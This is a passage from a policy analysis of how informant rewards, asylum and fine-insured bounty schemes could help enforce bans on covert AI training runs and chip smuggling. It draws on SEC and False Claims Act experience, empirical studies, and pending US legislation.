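Employment law offers little protection to a whistleblower whose employer controls the police. The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues would therefore require its members to offer whistleblowers and their families asylum or similar protection, along with travel documents and safe transit. It would forbid retaliation, including prosecution, and void any contract that prevented a report. Mistreating a whistleblower would breach the treaty. Inspectors at the International Atomic Energy Agency can't offer comparable protection, because neither the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty nor the agency's inspection agreements protect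 informants.

The asylum offer has precedents. A 1949 US law let the CIA bring in up to 100 people a year, including immediate family, for reasons of national security or intelligence. A 1992 law set aside up to 750 visas for scientists from the former Soviet Union with knowledge of weapons or other advanced technology. Either number should be enough for the few people likely to report on any one AI project. Scher and colleagues doubt that the 1951 Refugee Convention covers AI whistleblowers, so governments might have to amend it or write a separate agreement.

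However, one clause in the draft could expose informants. It would require the treaty's technical body to pass everything it received, unfiltered, to both the United States and China. Another clause tells the body to protect informants' identities, but in a secret team of ten, the content of a report may be enough to identify its author. An engineer on a hidden Chinese project who wrote to the body might therefore also be informing the Chinese government. The engineer would be safer going directly to another government, and the draft protects reports made that way.

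Asylum also doesn't help someone who cannot leave. Pasechnik defected during a visit to France, and Alibekov left after the Soviet Union had collapsed. A government that had learned from these cases would keep its best AI researchers at home, or let them travel only if their families stayed behind. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* suggests interviewing staff on neutral ground with guarantees of their safety. In November 2002 the UN Security Council gave its inspectors in Iraq the right to take scientists and their families abroad for interviews, but no scientists had gone abroad for interviews by the time of the invasion.

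Scher and colleagues considered paying whistleblowers but left this out of their draft because they thought governments might see it as paying citizens to betray their own countries.

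## What have paid-informant programmes achieved?

Scher and colleagues left payment out of their draft treaty, but the United States has paid people to expose fraud since the Civil War. It does so in two main ways. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which polices the financial markets, investigates tips itself and gives the informant a share of the penalty. Under the False Claims Act of 1863, an informant can sue the violator on the government's behalf (a qui tam action).

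| | SEC programme | False Claims Act |
|---|---|---|
| Violation | Breaches of securities law | False claims for government money |
| Who brings the case | The SEC | The informant, though the government can take over |
| Informant's share | 10–30% of the money collected | 15–25% if the government takes over, 25–30% if it doesn't |
| If officials are not interested | The informant gets nothing | The informant can continue alone, unless the government ends the case |

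Almost all the evidence on rewards comes from fraud, and the closest AI case is chip smuggling.

### Tips and awards at the SEC

Congress set up the SEC's programme in 2010, after the financial crisis. An informant has to volunteer original information, which can come from independent analysis or inside knowledge. If the tip leads to penalties of more than $1 million, the SEC pays between 10 and 30 per cent of what it collects. Grunewald describes one of the largest cases, in which insiders revealed that Merrill Lynch had used customers' cash for its own trading. Merrill paid $415 million in 2016, and in 2018 the SEC gave three informants $83 million, a fifth of that sum.

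The SEC's *Annual Report to Congress for Fiscal Year 2025* (2026) explains how officials choose the percentage. If the award is unlikely to exceed $5 million, they normally pay the full 30 per cent unless something counts against the informant. For larger awards, they pay more for significant information and help during the investigation, and less if the informant delayed unreasonably or took part in the violation. In fiscal 2025 they reduced eight awards for delay and four because the informant had taken part in the misconduct or profited from it. An insider who took part in a violation can therefore still earn a reward, which would matter for a covert AI project because the people who know most about it would be the ones doing the work.

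| Fiscal year (to 30 September) | People who received awards | Total awarded |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 68 | $600 million |
| 2024 | 47 | $255 million |
| 2025 | 48 | $60 million |
| 2026 | 65 | $158 million |

*SEC Annual Report Confirms Decline in Whistleblower Award Payments* (Whistleblower Network News) gives the totals for 2023 and 2024, and *SEC Issues Annual Whistleblower Report for 2026* (Smoak, 2026) gives those for 2026. One very large case can dominate a year's total, as in 2023, when a single informant received $279 million, almost half of the total.

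The SEC received about 27,000 tips in fiscal 2025, including 12,000 from just two people. It refused awards to 275 people. Even excluding those 12,000 tips, fewer than one tip in 300 seems to end in a payment. This is a rough estimate, because most awards go to people who sent their tips years earlier.

Payments are also hard to predict. The SEC denied all 24 claims it decided in the first quarter of fiscal 2026, according to Whistleblower Network News' *SEC Denies All Whistleblower Awards in First Quarter of 2026*. In August, Wang (2026), in *SEC Whistleblower Awards in FY 2026 Reach Historic Low in Average Size*, saw only a marginal increase on the previous year's payouts, but by the end of September the total had more than doubled.

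The SEC's programme had awarded informants more than $2.2 billion by June 2025. Since awards are 10 to 30 per cent of the penalties, Grunewald calculates that the penalties totalled between $7 billion and $22 billion. The SEC might have discovered some of these violations anyway, so the whole sum can't be credited to informants.

Total penalties are also falling. The SEC (2026) obtained orders for $1.095 billion in fiscal 2026, which WilmerHale's *Numbers Tell a Story, Just Not This One* (2026) describes as a continued decline. The law firm Outten & Golden (2026) notes that the agency lost 17 per cent of its staff in the previous year. Even an informant with excellent evidence depends on an agency having the staff and the will to use it.

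### Suing on the government's behalf

The False Claims Act penalises anyone who knowingly makes a false claim for government money, such as a clinic that bills for treatment it never gave. The violator owes three times the government's loss, plus a penalty for each claim. Willett (2026), in *United States ex rel. Jackson v. Ventavia Research Group*, a federal appeals court ruling, explains how a qui tam case proceeds:

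1. The informant files the suit in secret and sends it only to the government.
2. The government has 60 days, or longer if a judge agrees, to investigate the allegations.
3. It can then take over the case. If it declines, the informant may continue alone.
4. The government can still step in later for good cause, and can ask the court to dismiss the suit over the informant's objection.

The fourth step decided the case in which Willett was writing. Brook Jackson had worked for a company that ran test sites for Pfizer's Covid-19 vaccine, and she sued over the scientific integrity of the trials. The government first declined to take part, then intervened and had the suit dismissed, arguing among other things that the case conflicted with public-health policy. The appeals court upheld the dismissal on 13 November 2026. A government sheltering an AI company could end an inconvenient lawsuit the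 same way.

Recoveries under the act are far larger than the SEC's. Edward Baker (2026), in *The Joker's Wild*, puts them at more than $85 billion since 1986, when Congress increased the rewards. The Justice Department announced more than $6.8 billion for fiscal 2025 alone. Informants start most of the successful cases. In 2022, according to Grunewald, qui tam suits produced about 90 per cent of the $2.2 billion recovered.

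Defendants have long argued that qui tam is unconstitutional because it lets private people exercise the president's power to enforce the law. In 2024 a federal judge in Florida agreed in *Zafirov*, holding that an informant who sues for the government is in effect an officer of the United States and that this one had not been properly appointed. The Eleventh Circuit reversed her decision on 1 September 2026. According to Dinsmore's *In Zafirov, 11th Circuit Upholds FCA Qui Tam Provisions Under Appointments Clause*, the appeals judges reasoned that an informant is not an officer, because an officer holds a continuing position and an informant's role ends with the case.

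The dispute isn't over, because the Eleventh Circuit sent two related arguments about presidential power back to the Florida court. Holland & Knight (2026) calculated that the defendants had until 30 November to ask the Supreme Court to hear the case. Two other appeals courts are considering similar challenges. Three Supreme Court justices said in 2023 that there were substantial arguments against qui tam, but in May 2026 the Court turned down a chance to settle the matter. The SEC's model avoids this problem because a government agency brings the cases.

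Informants could already bring qui tam suits against some AI companies. If a developer sold services to the government and falsely certified that it obeyed export rules, for instance, an employee might be able to sue over the false certificate. Such a suit wouldn't work against a developer that took no public money.

### Waiting for the money

Informants often wait years. For a 2010 paper, Kesselheim, Studdert and Mello interviewed 26 people who had brought qui tam suits against drug companies. The cases had taken about five years on average. Some cases take much longer. In a suit against the drug company Janssen that began in 2012, a jury found for the informants, but in 2026 the appeals court referred the case to mediation. In recent years the US tax authority, which also pays for tips, has taken more than ten years on average to pay its larger awards.

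The Justice Department (2026) announced a faster programme on 20 October, which will pay $10,000 to $30,000 for information that leads to criminal charges, without waiting for a conviction or a fine. An informant can still qualify for a larger reward later if the case brings in a lot of money. According to the department's *Whistleblower Rewards Program* (2026), the tip must concern health-care fraud or fraud on certain government benefits, and the informant must not have actively taken part in the fraud. A tip about chip smuggling would therefore not qualify.

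Edward Baker, writing for a network of former Justice Department staff, expects the programme to be less effective and less transparent than existing ones and fears that it could erode the rule of law. He argues that it largely duplicates a 2024 Justice Department scheme for reporting corporate crime and overlaps with the False Claims Act, but he accepts that slow payment is a problem for people who have risked their careers. He seems to overstate the duplication, since the 2024 scheme pays only when a company forfeits more than $1 million, whereas the new programme can reward someone who exposes a criminal with no money left to take.

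The payments are small, however, with a maximum of $30,000. According to figures that Ganz and Koch cite, an Anthropic engineer receives at least $245,000 a year in shares or similar rights, about eight times that amount. The reward is more likely to persuade a warehouse worker or a graduate student.

### Does money bring in more reports, or better ones?

The best-known study of who exposes fraud, by Dyck, Morse and Zingales (2010), examined 216 alleged frauds at large American companies between 1996 and 2004 and identified who first exposed each one. No single group exposed most of them. Employees exposed 17 per cent, journalists and industry regulators 13 per cent each, and the SEC only 7 per cent.

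"Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?" compares health care with other industries to see whether money mattered. The government pays for much of American health care, so employees there can often bring qui tam suits, which pay them a share of any money recovered. Employees exposed 41 per cent of frauds in health care but only 14 per cent elsewhere. Rewards may not explain all of that difference, because health-care staff may also see better evidence of fraud. A false bill is easier to recognise than misleading accounts.

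Among employees whose identity became known, 82 per cent said they had lost their job, quit under pressure or had their responsibilities significantly changed.

Dey, Heese and Pérez-Cavazos (2021) used False Claims Act cases to test what happens when the financial incentive grows. Informants filed more suits, and the Justice Department spent longer investigating, took over a larger share of the cases and settled a larger share. If the extra suits had been mainly weak, as critics of rewards predict, officials should have rejected more of them.

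Informants often deny that they reported for the money. Only six of the 26 people in the drug-company interviews had specifically set out to use the qui tam law. This is consistent with the other studies, since a reward may matter most to people who would otherwise find reporting too risky. People who have collected a few million dollars may also remember their motives as nobler than they were.

Protection from hardship also seems to encourage reporting. In another study, Heese and Pérez-Cavazos found that workers filed more safety complaints with the government after their state increased unemployment benefits. Nobody paid these workers to complain, but they had less to lose if their employer dismissed them.

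### Do rewards deter violations?

A programme that exposed nobody could still succeed by deterring companies from breaking the law. Deterrence is harder to measure than detection because researchers can't observe frauds that didn't happen. They need a comparison group of companies that faced the same economy but a different risk of being reported by informants.

Berger and Lee (2022) used differences in state law to study the effect of the SEC's programme on accounting fraud. Some states already allowed informants to sue over frauds that harmed the state's pension funds, so companies whose shares those funds held faced paid informants before the SEC's programme began. After 2010, the likelihood of accounting fraud fell by 12 to 22 per cent in companies newly exposed to paid informants, compared with those already exposed.

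Leder-Luis studied the False Claims Act's effect on Medicare, the public health insurance for older Americans. He compared spending on four kinds of overbilling, after informants had exposed them, with spending on similar treatments. The settlements came to $1.9 billion, and he estimated that they saved Medicare a further $18.9 billion by deterring the same conduct. This ten-to-one ratio may be unusually high because he chose major cases, and smaller ones probably deter less.

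Both studies concern conduct that companies can repeat for years and can quietly stop. A hospital that hears of a rival's settlement can change its billing the next month. But a developer that needs only one prohibited training run to overtake its competitors might accept a high risk of a later fine.

### Experiments on rewards and protection

In a laboratory experiment, where researchers can change one incentive at a time, Butler, Serra and Spagnolo (2020) had participants play managers, who could break a rule to benefit their firm at the public's expense, and employees, who could report them. Rewards made employees significantly more likely to report. They also did little to weaken other motives, contrary to a common worry that people who are paid to report stop treating it as a matter of conscience.

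In some rounds the public could also express approval or disapproval of the informant. This increased reporting when people were well aware of the harm the violation caused, and reduced it when they weren't. The finding is discouraging for AI, because a secret training run may harm nobody until much later, and many of the informant's colleagues may not believe it was dangerous.

Protecting informants can also encourage false reports. Mechtenberg, Muehlheusser and Roider (2020) ran an experiment in which an underperforming employee could make a false accusation to avoid dismissal. When protection was easy to obtain, employees made more true reports but also more false ones, and the participants playing prosecutors had less reason to investigate. Requiring facts to support the accusation reduced the problem. A similar rule might suit AI companies, where an employee could point to a log or an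 account, but it would also exclude anyone who saw only a suspicious fragment.

These laboratory experiments isolate cause and effect better than court records do, but the stakes are modest, and participants do not risk their careers or prison.

### How chip smuggling comes to light

Most of the well-known smuggling cases became public without a paid informant. Grunewald describes several, as does IAPS's *Issue Brief*. Grunewald works at IAPS, a think tank that supports rewards for export tips, so the two accounts are not independent.

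| Case | Reported size | How it came to light |
|---|---|---|
| Chips that TSMC made for Huawei | More than 2.9 million dies, the silicon cores of chips | A research firm took a Huawei chip apart |
| Three smuggling operations reported in 2024 | Nearly 10,000 H100s, worth about $230 million | Journalists interviewed smugglers and checked records and warehouses |
| Servers that suspects allegedly sent on from Singapore | $390 million | An anonymous tip to the Singaporean authorities |
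| Servers diverted to Russia through an Indian drug company | Nearly 9,000 H100s, worth about $300 million | Press reports |
| Supermicro's alleged sales to a Russian distributor | Millions of dollars | A report by Hindenburg Research, a short seller |

Singapore's police arrested three people in early 2025 based on the tip. This is the only case in the table in which an informant is known to have started an official investigation, although prosecutors may be protecting informants in others. Some of the outsiders had their own financial motive. A short seller, for example, bets that a company's share price will fall, so it profits from exposing the company's misconduct without being paid by the government.

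Outsiders can also discover a scheme very late, as they did in the Huawei case. An employee who noticed the false customer early could have stopped much of the production by reporting it. Staff at resellers, server makers and foreign data centres are well placed to notice such schemes, but they now have little to gain from reporting them.

People who report export violations might use one existing programme, run by FinCEN, the US Treasury's financial-crime agency. It rewards tips about money laundering and breaches of sanctions, and the Bureau of Industry and Security has encouraged people to report export violations there. But IAPS points out that an informant qualifies only if the Treasury or the Justice Department takes action, so a tip that leads only to a civil penalty from the Bureau earns no reward.

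### The Stop Stealing Our Chips Act

A bill in Congress would close this gap by giving the Bureau a programme modelled on the SEC's. Senators Mike Rounds, a Republican, and Mark Warner, a Democrat, introduced it in April 2025, and members of the House introduced their own version in December. The Senate passed the bill unanimously in May 2026 (Office of Senator Mark Warner, *Warner, Rounds Legislation to Prevent Smuggling of American Semiconductors into China*, 2026). It still needs House approval and the president's signature. If the House doesn't pass it before this Congress ends on 3 January 2027, supporters will have to start again.

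The main terms of the U.S. House of Representatives' *Stop Stealing our Chips Act* are:

| Subject | Proposed rule |
|---|---|
| Who can claim | Any individual, American or foreign, except federal employees doing their jobs and people on certain sanctions or export blacklists |
| Information | Original, voluntary and drawn from the person's own knowledge or analysis |
| Minimum case | A fine of more than $1 million |
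| Award | 10–30% of the fine collected, shared if several people reported |
| Anonymity | Informants can report anonymously or through a lawyer, but may have to give their names to receive the award |
| First decision | Within 60 days, officials decide whether the report is credible and, if so, open an investigation |
| Funding | Fines from cases that informants started or made possible |

The scheme needs foreign informants because most diversion happens abroad, and the SEC's experience suggests that they would come forward. The SEC has received tips from more than 130 countries, and in fiscal 2025 China was among the top five foreign countries by number of tips.

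Some of the people best placed to detect smuggling would have trouble collecting a reward. The bill generally excludes compliance staff and internal auditors, who might be the first to see a forged certificate about a chip's final user. They can claim only in certain cases, such as when the company is obstructing an investigation or when 120 days have passed since they reported the problem internally. Another exception covers conduct likely to cause "significant financial harm". That makes sense for securities fraud but may not cover chip smuggling, because a shipment to a foreign army may not cost investors anything.

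The same exceptions apply to people who obtained their evidence by committing a crime. IAPS thinks this may be too generous. As written, the exceptions might let someone who stole a company's files claim a reward after waiting 120 days, which would encourage the kind of copying that a restriction on AI should discourage.

The promise of anonymity also has limits. Officials could share an informant's identity with foreign police who gave assurances of confidentiality, and might have to reveal it to the defendant in a public case. The bill would let employees who suffer retaliation sue to get their jobs back and recover twice their lost pay, but this remedy would probably be weak for workers abroad, such as a clerk at a Malaysian reseller. In 2014 a US appeals court held that the SEC programme's similar protection did not cover a Siemens employee in China.

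Staff shortages could slow the programme. In mid-2025 the Bureau had one officer investigating violations across Southeast Asia and Australasia, according to Grunewald. Its budget has since grown by 23 per cent. The U.S. Senate's *Stop Stealing our Chips Act* (2025), as Rounds and Warner first introduced it, would have given officials 180 days to finish all but the most complex investigations, while the House version would require only that they finish within a "reasonable amount of time".

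The House text puts money into the fund only from cases that depended on an informant. Grunewald and IAPS argue that the fund could soon support itself because the Bureau already collects substantial penalties every year, but penalties from the Bureau's ordinary work would not count. The Bureau would therefore have to investigate the first tips with its existing budget. The awards should be easier to pay, since each successful case would bring in more than the informant received.

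### What an informant could earn

Large chip-smuggling deals are common enough to make the possible rewards impressive. The Office of Senator Mike Rounds' *Rounds Legislation to Prevent Smuggling of American Semiconductors into China* refers to reports of at least eight Chinese networks that have each made deals worth more than $100 million. The Bureau can impose a civil penalty of up to twice the value of a transaction. For a $100 million shipment, the largest possible award would come from:

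- a maximum penalty of 2 × $100 million = $200 million
- a minimum award of 10% × $200 million = $20 million
- a maximum award of 30% × $200 million = $60 million

The actual figure would usually be lower, because the Bureau seldom imposes the maximum fine. In 2023 it fined the hard-drive maker Seagate $300 million for selling Huawei drives worth about $1.1 billion. That was about 27 per cent of the value of the sales, and the law allows up to 200 per cent. At the same rate, the $100 million shipment would bring a fine of $27 million and an award of roughly $3 million to $8 million. That would still be a life-changing sum for most people, but it is close to what all informants together could have earned in an ordinary year. According to IAPS, the Bureau's median annual penalties since 2011 are $29 million.

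A second reduction matters more. The award is a share of the money collected, and collecting is often the hard part:

| Amount collected on the $200 million penalty | Award at 10% | Award at 30% |
|---|---|---|
| $200 million | $20 million | $60 million |
| $20 million | $2 million | $6 million |
| $1 million | $100,000 | $300,000 |
| Nothing | Nothing | Nothing |

The SEC's programme shows that the outcome in the last row can happen. In fiscal 2025 the SEC approved an award for someone who had explained complicated transactions, identified key witnesses and saved officials a lot of time. But it had collected no money from the violator when it issued the decision, so it paid the informant nothing.

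### Foreign resellers who cannot pay

Chip smuggling often passes through small resellers in places such as Singapore and Malaysia. Such a firm may have an office, a bank account and a few employees, yet handle servers worth far more than everything it owns. If it has no assets in the United States, the Bureau needs a foreign government's help to collect even a modest fine. That government may have other priorities, and the owners can close the firm and open another. Insiders who understand this will see little point in taking the risk of informing.

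Grunewald replies that many companies in the supply chain are large and can be made to pay. Supermicro is based in California, and TSMC is Taiwanese but does a lot of business in the United States. This is a fair answer when a large company broke the rules, but the reseller may have deceived it. The Bureau is also unlikely to fine a company without showing what the company knew.

The United States can also punish a foreign reseller by blacklisting it, which cuts it off from American technology. This may hurt the firm more than a fine that nobody expects to collect. But blacklisting brings in no money, so the informant who made it possible would receive no award.

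Seizing the chips might get around the problem, because a rack of servers is worth a lot even when its owner is bankrupt. The House bill mentions forfeited property among the grounds for a reward, but its award formula and its rules on what goes into the fund count only fines. Congress could correct this with a short amendment giving informants a share of the proceeds from forfeited property.

### Which results apply to a covert AI project?

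An established AI company that broke a training ban would be much like the companies in the fraud studies, with a large staff, internal records and enough money to pay a fine. Rewards would probably produce more reports about such a company, and the False Claims Act research suggests that many of the extra reports would be useful. In the earlier calculation, 100 people who each had a 1 per cent chance of reporting gave a 63 per cent chance of at least one report. If a reward doubled each person's chance, the figure would rise to 87 per cent. The doubling is only an illustration, because no study has measured the effect of rewards on AI staff. Rewards would also make no difference in a team where everyone was too loyal to talk.

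Awards would need to be large. The average SEC award in fiscal 2026 was about $2.4 million, a little over four years' pay for the Anthropic engineer. Someone who expected to become unemployable at 35 might not think that enough, especially given the chance of receiving nothing.

Speed is a bigger difference between fraud and covert AI development. A fraud is often still worth stopping after several years, but a banned training run could finish before an official reads the tip. The chip bill's 60-day review would be quick enough only for slower projects, such as a data centre under construction. For short runs, most of the benefit would have to come from deterrence, and the deterrence studies are least useful for predicting the behaviour of someone who needs to break the rule only once.

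A percentage reward would work poorly against a small research team, because three academics with a few chips could not pay a fine large enough for a share of it to tempt an informant. A fixed payment like the Justice Department's would fit that case better, because the reward would not depend on how much the violator could pay.

No foreign state will pay a fine for its own secret AI programme, so rewards for exposing one would need another source of funding. Governments have sometimes paid informants from their own budgets. In 2003 the US State Department's Rewards for Justice programme paid $30 million to the informant who revealed where Saddam Hussein's two sons were hiding. A government could make a similar offer for the location of a hidden data centre, but an engineer who accepted it would have to leave the country to spend the money.

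## How would a bounty paid from the violator's fine work?

Under the SEC's programme, an informant gets nothing if the violator cannot pay. A fine-insured bounty would avoid this by having an insurer guarantee the fine that funds the informant's reward. The idea began as a plan to replace most of the criminal justice system, and the writer Andrew Quinn has adapted it to stop AI development. No country has tried either version.

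### Hanson's plan for ordinary crime

Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University, set out the general scheme in 2018 in *Privately Enforced & Punished Crime*. He wanted to break what Americans call the "blue wall of silence", police officers' habit of covering up for one another. Legislatures would still decide what counts as a crime, and courts would still decide who is guilty. Private firms would do most of the rest, through three changes:

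- Everybody would have to carry insurance against fines for breaking the law, with cover of at least a few million dollars.
- Fines would replace prison as the official punishment for every crime except being uninsured.
- Anyone could become a bounty hunter, who investigates a crime, takes the case to court and receives a set payment if the court convicts.

The insurer would pay the fine and then punish its client in whatever way their contract allowed. In *Who Vouches For You?*, a short summary of the plan, Hanson suggests that clients could lower their premiums by agreeing in advance to prison or exile, to a curfew, or to letting the insurer read their emails. In the slides for his talk *Privatizing Crime Detecting & Enforcing*, he adds that an insurer could drop a client only at a known renewal date. Without that rule, it could cancel the policy as soon as it suspected a crime.

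The fine and the bounty would be separate sums. The fine determines how hard clients and insurers try to prevent a crime, and the bounty determines how hard hunters look for it. Hanson's follow-up, *Bounty Hunter Blackmail*, argues that the fine should be much larger than the bounty, because it has to cover the harm done by the crime as well as the cost of catching offenders. Competition among hunters would raise that cost to nearly the whole bounty.

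Hanson says many people had proposed similar changes before. In 1974, for example, the economists Gary Becker and George Stigler suggested paying law enforcers out of the fines they collect. Hanson says he isn't sure how far bounty hunters should be allowed to intrude on privacy.

### Quinn's version for AI

Quinn applies the scheme only to technologies that might end civilisation. He has developed it in a short early essay, a longer post in April 2025 and a website, Extinction Bounties. According to the site's *Intellectual History of Fine-Insured Bounties*, the early essay argued that even a moderate fine could deter AI research if a colleague might report it. The scheme is one advocate's proposal, and the site describes its contents as theoretical. The site's *Next Steps* recommends pilot schemes in easier fields first.

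Suppose a country bans training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP and a company with 100 staff secretly carries one out. The scheme would work as follows:

1. Before any of this happens, the legislature defines the offence.
2. It also sets the fine and the informant's share.
3. Somebody gathers evidence. An engineer might know where the logs are, or a professional bounty hunter might buy tips from the electricians.
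4. A court decides whether the company and its staff broke the law.
5. Their insurers pay the fines and recover what they can from their clients.
6. The informant collects the bounty.

Quinn is vague about the first two steps. Extinction Bounties' *The Goal* would leave the exact offence "a little fuzzy", with existing models permitted and more powerful new ones probably not. That would be a mistake, because insurers can't set a premium for an offence they can't define, and American courts strike down criminal laws that ordinary people can't understand. Fines for exceeding a FLOP cap would be much easier to insure than fines for research that "significantly increases" a model's capabilities.

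The informant's share also varies from page to page. *The Goal* would give the whole fine to whoever reports first, but an example in Extinction Bounties' *The Catches* has a $50 million fine and a $10 million bounty.

### How large would the fine have to be?

A purely financial calculation deters a violation if the chance of conviction multiplied by the fine exceeds the expected gain. For a company that expects to gain $50 million:

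| Chance of conviction | Fine needed |
|---|---|
| 10% | More than $500 million |
| 30% | More than $167 million |
| 60% | More than $83 million |
| 90% | More than $56 million |

A bounty is supposed to move the company down this table. It should make a report more likely, especially in a large team, but not every report leads to a conviction. Extinction Bounties' *The Gist* predicts that the chances of detection and successful prosecution would climb rapidly towards 100 per cent. Its main evidence is two very large awards, including about $266 million for a former employee of the drug company Biogen who had documented secret payments to doctors. These cases show that some insiders talk, but not how many stay silent. The full size of the Soviet biological weapons programme, for example, stayed hidden for 15 years.

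Hanson bases the fine on the harm a crime does to society instead of the offender's gain. He divides the harm by the chance of being caught and adds the cost of enforcement. A crime that does $50 million of harm and has a 10 per cent chance of detection would carry a fine of $500 million, plus enforcement costs. On average, offenders pay for the harm they do, so anyone who gains more than that will still break the law. Hanson can accept this for ordinary crimes, since the fine compensates everyone else, but supporters of an AI ban could not, because they want to prevent the training run altogether.

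The rule also gives absurd results for human extinction. Extinction Bounties' *How large should an extinction bounty be?* values each of 8.2 billion lives at $10 million, close to the figures US agencies use. If a project has a one-in-a-million chance of killing everyone, the expected harm is:

8.2 billion × $10 million × 0.000001 = $82 billion

With a 60 per cent chance of detection, the fine would be about $137 billion. At a one-in-a-thousand chance of extinction, the harm alone would be $82 trillion, most of a year's world output. Experts' estimates of the chance of extinction differ by far more than a factor of a thousand, so the rule can't produce a single figure, even in principle.

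Quinn replies that deterrence doesn't require anything like these sums. He suggests a fine of about $1 million per person, arguing that a talented young researcher has many other careers to choose from. A single fine of that size might still be too small. If a secret project paid an engineer $500,000 a year more than a lawful job, two years there would bring in an extra $1 million, while the expected fine would be $600,000 if the chance of conviction were 60 per cent. Quinn would therefore let informants claim a new fine for every day the work continues. A team of 100 would owe $100 million after one day and $3 billion after a month.

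### What one member of the team could earn

Fining each person separately makes betrayal very profitable in a large team. If a court fined 100 people $1 million each and the whole sum went to the member who reported them, that member would pay $1 million and collect $100 million. The incentive is much weaker in a small team, as the table shows for two possible shares of the fines.

| Team size | Informant's net gain, whole fine | Informant's net gain, 20% share | Team's loss if it reports itself, whole fine | Team's loss if it reports itself, 20% share |
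|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | $99 million | $19 million | Nothing | $80 million |
| 10 | $9 million | $1 million | Nothing | $8 million |
| 3 | $2 million | −$0.4 million | Nothing | $2.4 million |
| 1 | Nothing | −$0.8 million | Nothing | $0.8 million |

The fourth column shows a serious flaw in the version that pays out the whole fine. A team could finish its banned training run, choose one member to report everybody, and share the bounty, which would return the whole fine to the people who had paid it. *The Gist* tells a story in which a drug dealer and his two couriers get rich by turning themselves in along with their supplier and customers. Quinn welcomes this because it breaks up the gang. But although a drug gang that confesses has stopped selling drugs, an AI team may already have copied its weights abroad by the time it confesses.

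Extinction Bounties' *What About Turning Yourself In?* argues that a confession leaves a permanent record and would make the person almost uninsurable in the industry. That might not worry someone who had just finished the only training run they wanted to do. Hanson's version avoids the problem because when offenders quickly turn themselves in, they would pay a lower fine and nobody would receive a bounty.

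Paying the informant 20 per cent would also avoid this problem, and in large teams it would barely weaken the incentive to report, because $19 million is still a fortune. In a team of three, the informant would lose money by reporting unless the legislature also waived the informant's own fine. However, when the bounty is smaller than the fine, a violator could pay the informant more than the bounty to stay silent and still pay less than the fine.

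### Would an insurer cover a banned act?

In *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, Trout (2025) argues that insurance can reduce only accidents, because people can't buy cover for harm they cause on purpose. Trout writes, "Insurers will never replace the police." Trout works for a company that insures AI, so this argument goes against Trout's commercial interest. In California, where many AI companies are based, the insurance code bars insurers from paying for a client's wilful acts.

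Extinction Bounties' *But Who Would Insure a Criminal?* answers that insurers would protect honest people, such as a software engineer who breaks the rule by accident or is falsely accused. Insurers would charge risky clients more and drop the riskiest. Bounty hunters would then investigate anyone who had lost their insurance.

This reasonably describes how insurers behave, but it gives up the guarantee the scheme was supposed to provide. If an insurer can refuse to pay for a deliberate violation, an informant who exposes a covert AI project can be paid only from the violators' own assets. LawAI, an institute that studies AI law, lists refusal to pay after gross negligence or recklessness among insurers' normal tools. The guarantee would then cover accidents, where informants hardly need it, but not the deliberate projects the scheme is meant to expose.

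A legislature could instead require the insurer to pay in every case and recover the money from its client afterwards, which is closer to what Hanson has in mind. Car insurance offers a precedent. In *Hardy v Motor Insurers' Bureau* (1964), the English Court of Appeal made the industry's fund for uninsured drivers compensate a man whom a driver had deliberately injured. But under such a rule, insurers would have to price the risk that their clients deliberately commit crimes.

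Extinction Bounties' *The Hook* explains that an insurer can cover a $1,000 fine for $10 a year only if fewer than 1 per cent of its clients incur the fine. If the fine were $1 million, an ordinary software engineer and someone on a secret project would both describe themselves as software engineers on the application form. The ordinary engineer, with a 1 in 10,000 chance of conviction, would cost the insurer $100 a year. The person on the secret project, with a 60 per cent chance, would cost $600,000, more than the median Anthropic engineer earns.

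The insurer could tell them apart only by monitoring them. Extinction Bounties' *The Forward* describes how an insurer could use audits, compulsory logs and live data from the client's equipment, with lower premiums for clients who agree. This would move some surveillance from the state to private companies without making it less intrusive. The Fourth Amendment restricts only the government and those acting for it, so an insurer might be able to demand emails that the police would need a warrant to read.

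### When do insurers make their clients safer?

Trout argues that insurance makes firms more careful only under two conditions. Firms must already have a reason to be careless, such as overconfident founders, a race for market share, or too few assets to pay for the harm they might cause. The insurer's efforts to reduce risk must also outweigh the carelessness that insurance encourages, known as moral hazard. Trout finds that insurers make more effort with large commercial clients than with consumers or small businesses, and more when a single loss could be enormous. One American study found that drivers who let their insurer monitor them became 30 per cent safer.

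A known AI company fits these conditions fairly well. An insurer that inspected its plans might prevent some accidental breaches of a research ban. For catastrophic accidents, Trout recommends compulsory cover from one specialised insurer, preferably a mutual owned by the developers. Under a training ban, a mutual would give each company a financial reason to watch its competitors, because every member would help pay the others' fines.

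Inspection by an insurer doesn't suit a covert project. The staff would hide their work from the insurer as well as from the government, and the project might consist of a few people whose premiums were too small to pay for an inspection.

The insurer might also prefer not to find out about violations. Trout reports that some cyber insurers have hired lawyers who helped clients bury damaging information, since an insurer saves money whenever a client escapes liability, whether or not anyone is safer. A reader of *Who Vouches For You?* similarly objected to Hanson's plan that insurers would have good reason to avoid collecting evidence against their clients. The story in *The Forward*, which is meant to promote the scheme, illustrates the danger. An insurer obtains proof that a company is cutting corners, uses it to set premiums and keeps it from the public. After the company fails, people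 at the insurer reportedly sell the evidence to its founder.

Suppose an insurer discovers a client's covert project, which carries a $100 million fine that the insurer would have to cover, and there is a 60 per cent chance that someone else will expose it. Staying silent costs the insurer $60 million on average, while reporting the client costs the full $100 million unless the insurer can refuse to pay. Hanson would lower the fine if the insurer came forward quickly, but here it would have to fall below $60 million for the insurer to gain by reporting, or below $10 million if the chance of exposure were only 10 per cent. A legal duty to report, with a penalty for concealment, would probably be cheaper than reducing the fine. Trout also favours clear, strict liability because it leaves insurers less to gain from legal manoeuvres.

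Insurance might be more useful for the chip-export rules already in force. The Bureau of Industry and Security could require a foreign reseller to prove it was insured before granting it a licence. If 5 per cent of insured shipments (an invented figure) led to a fine of $27 million, the cost would average $1.35 million per shipment, or 1.35 per cent of the price of servers worth $100 million. The insurer would have a reason to visit the warehouse, but it would still have to pay when the reseller had lied.

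### When the fine is more than anyone can pay

Trout estimates that commercial insurers could cover at most about $20 billion for one company. A fine of $500 million is well within that limit. The $82 billion from Hanson's rule is about four times the limit, and insurers would not cover it at any premium.

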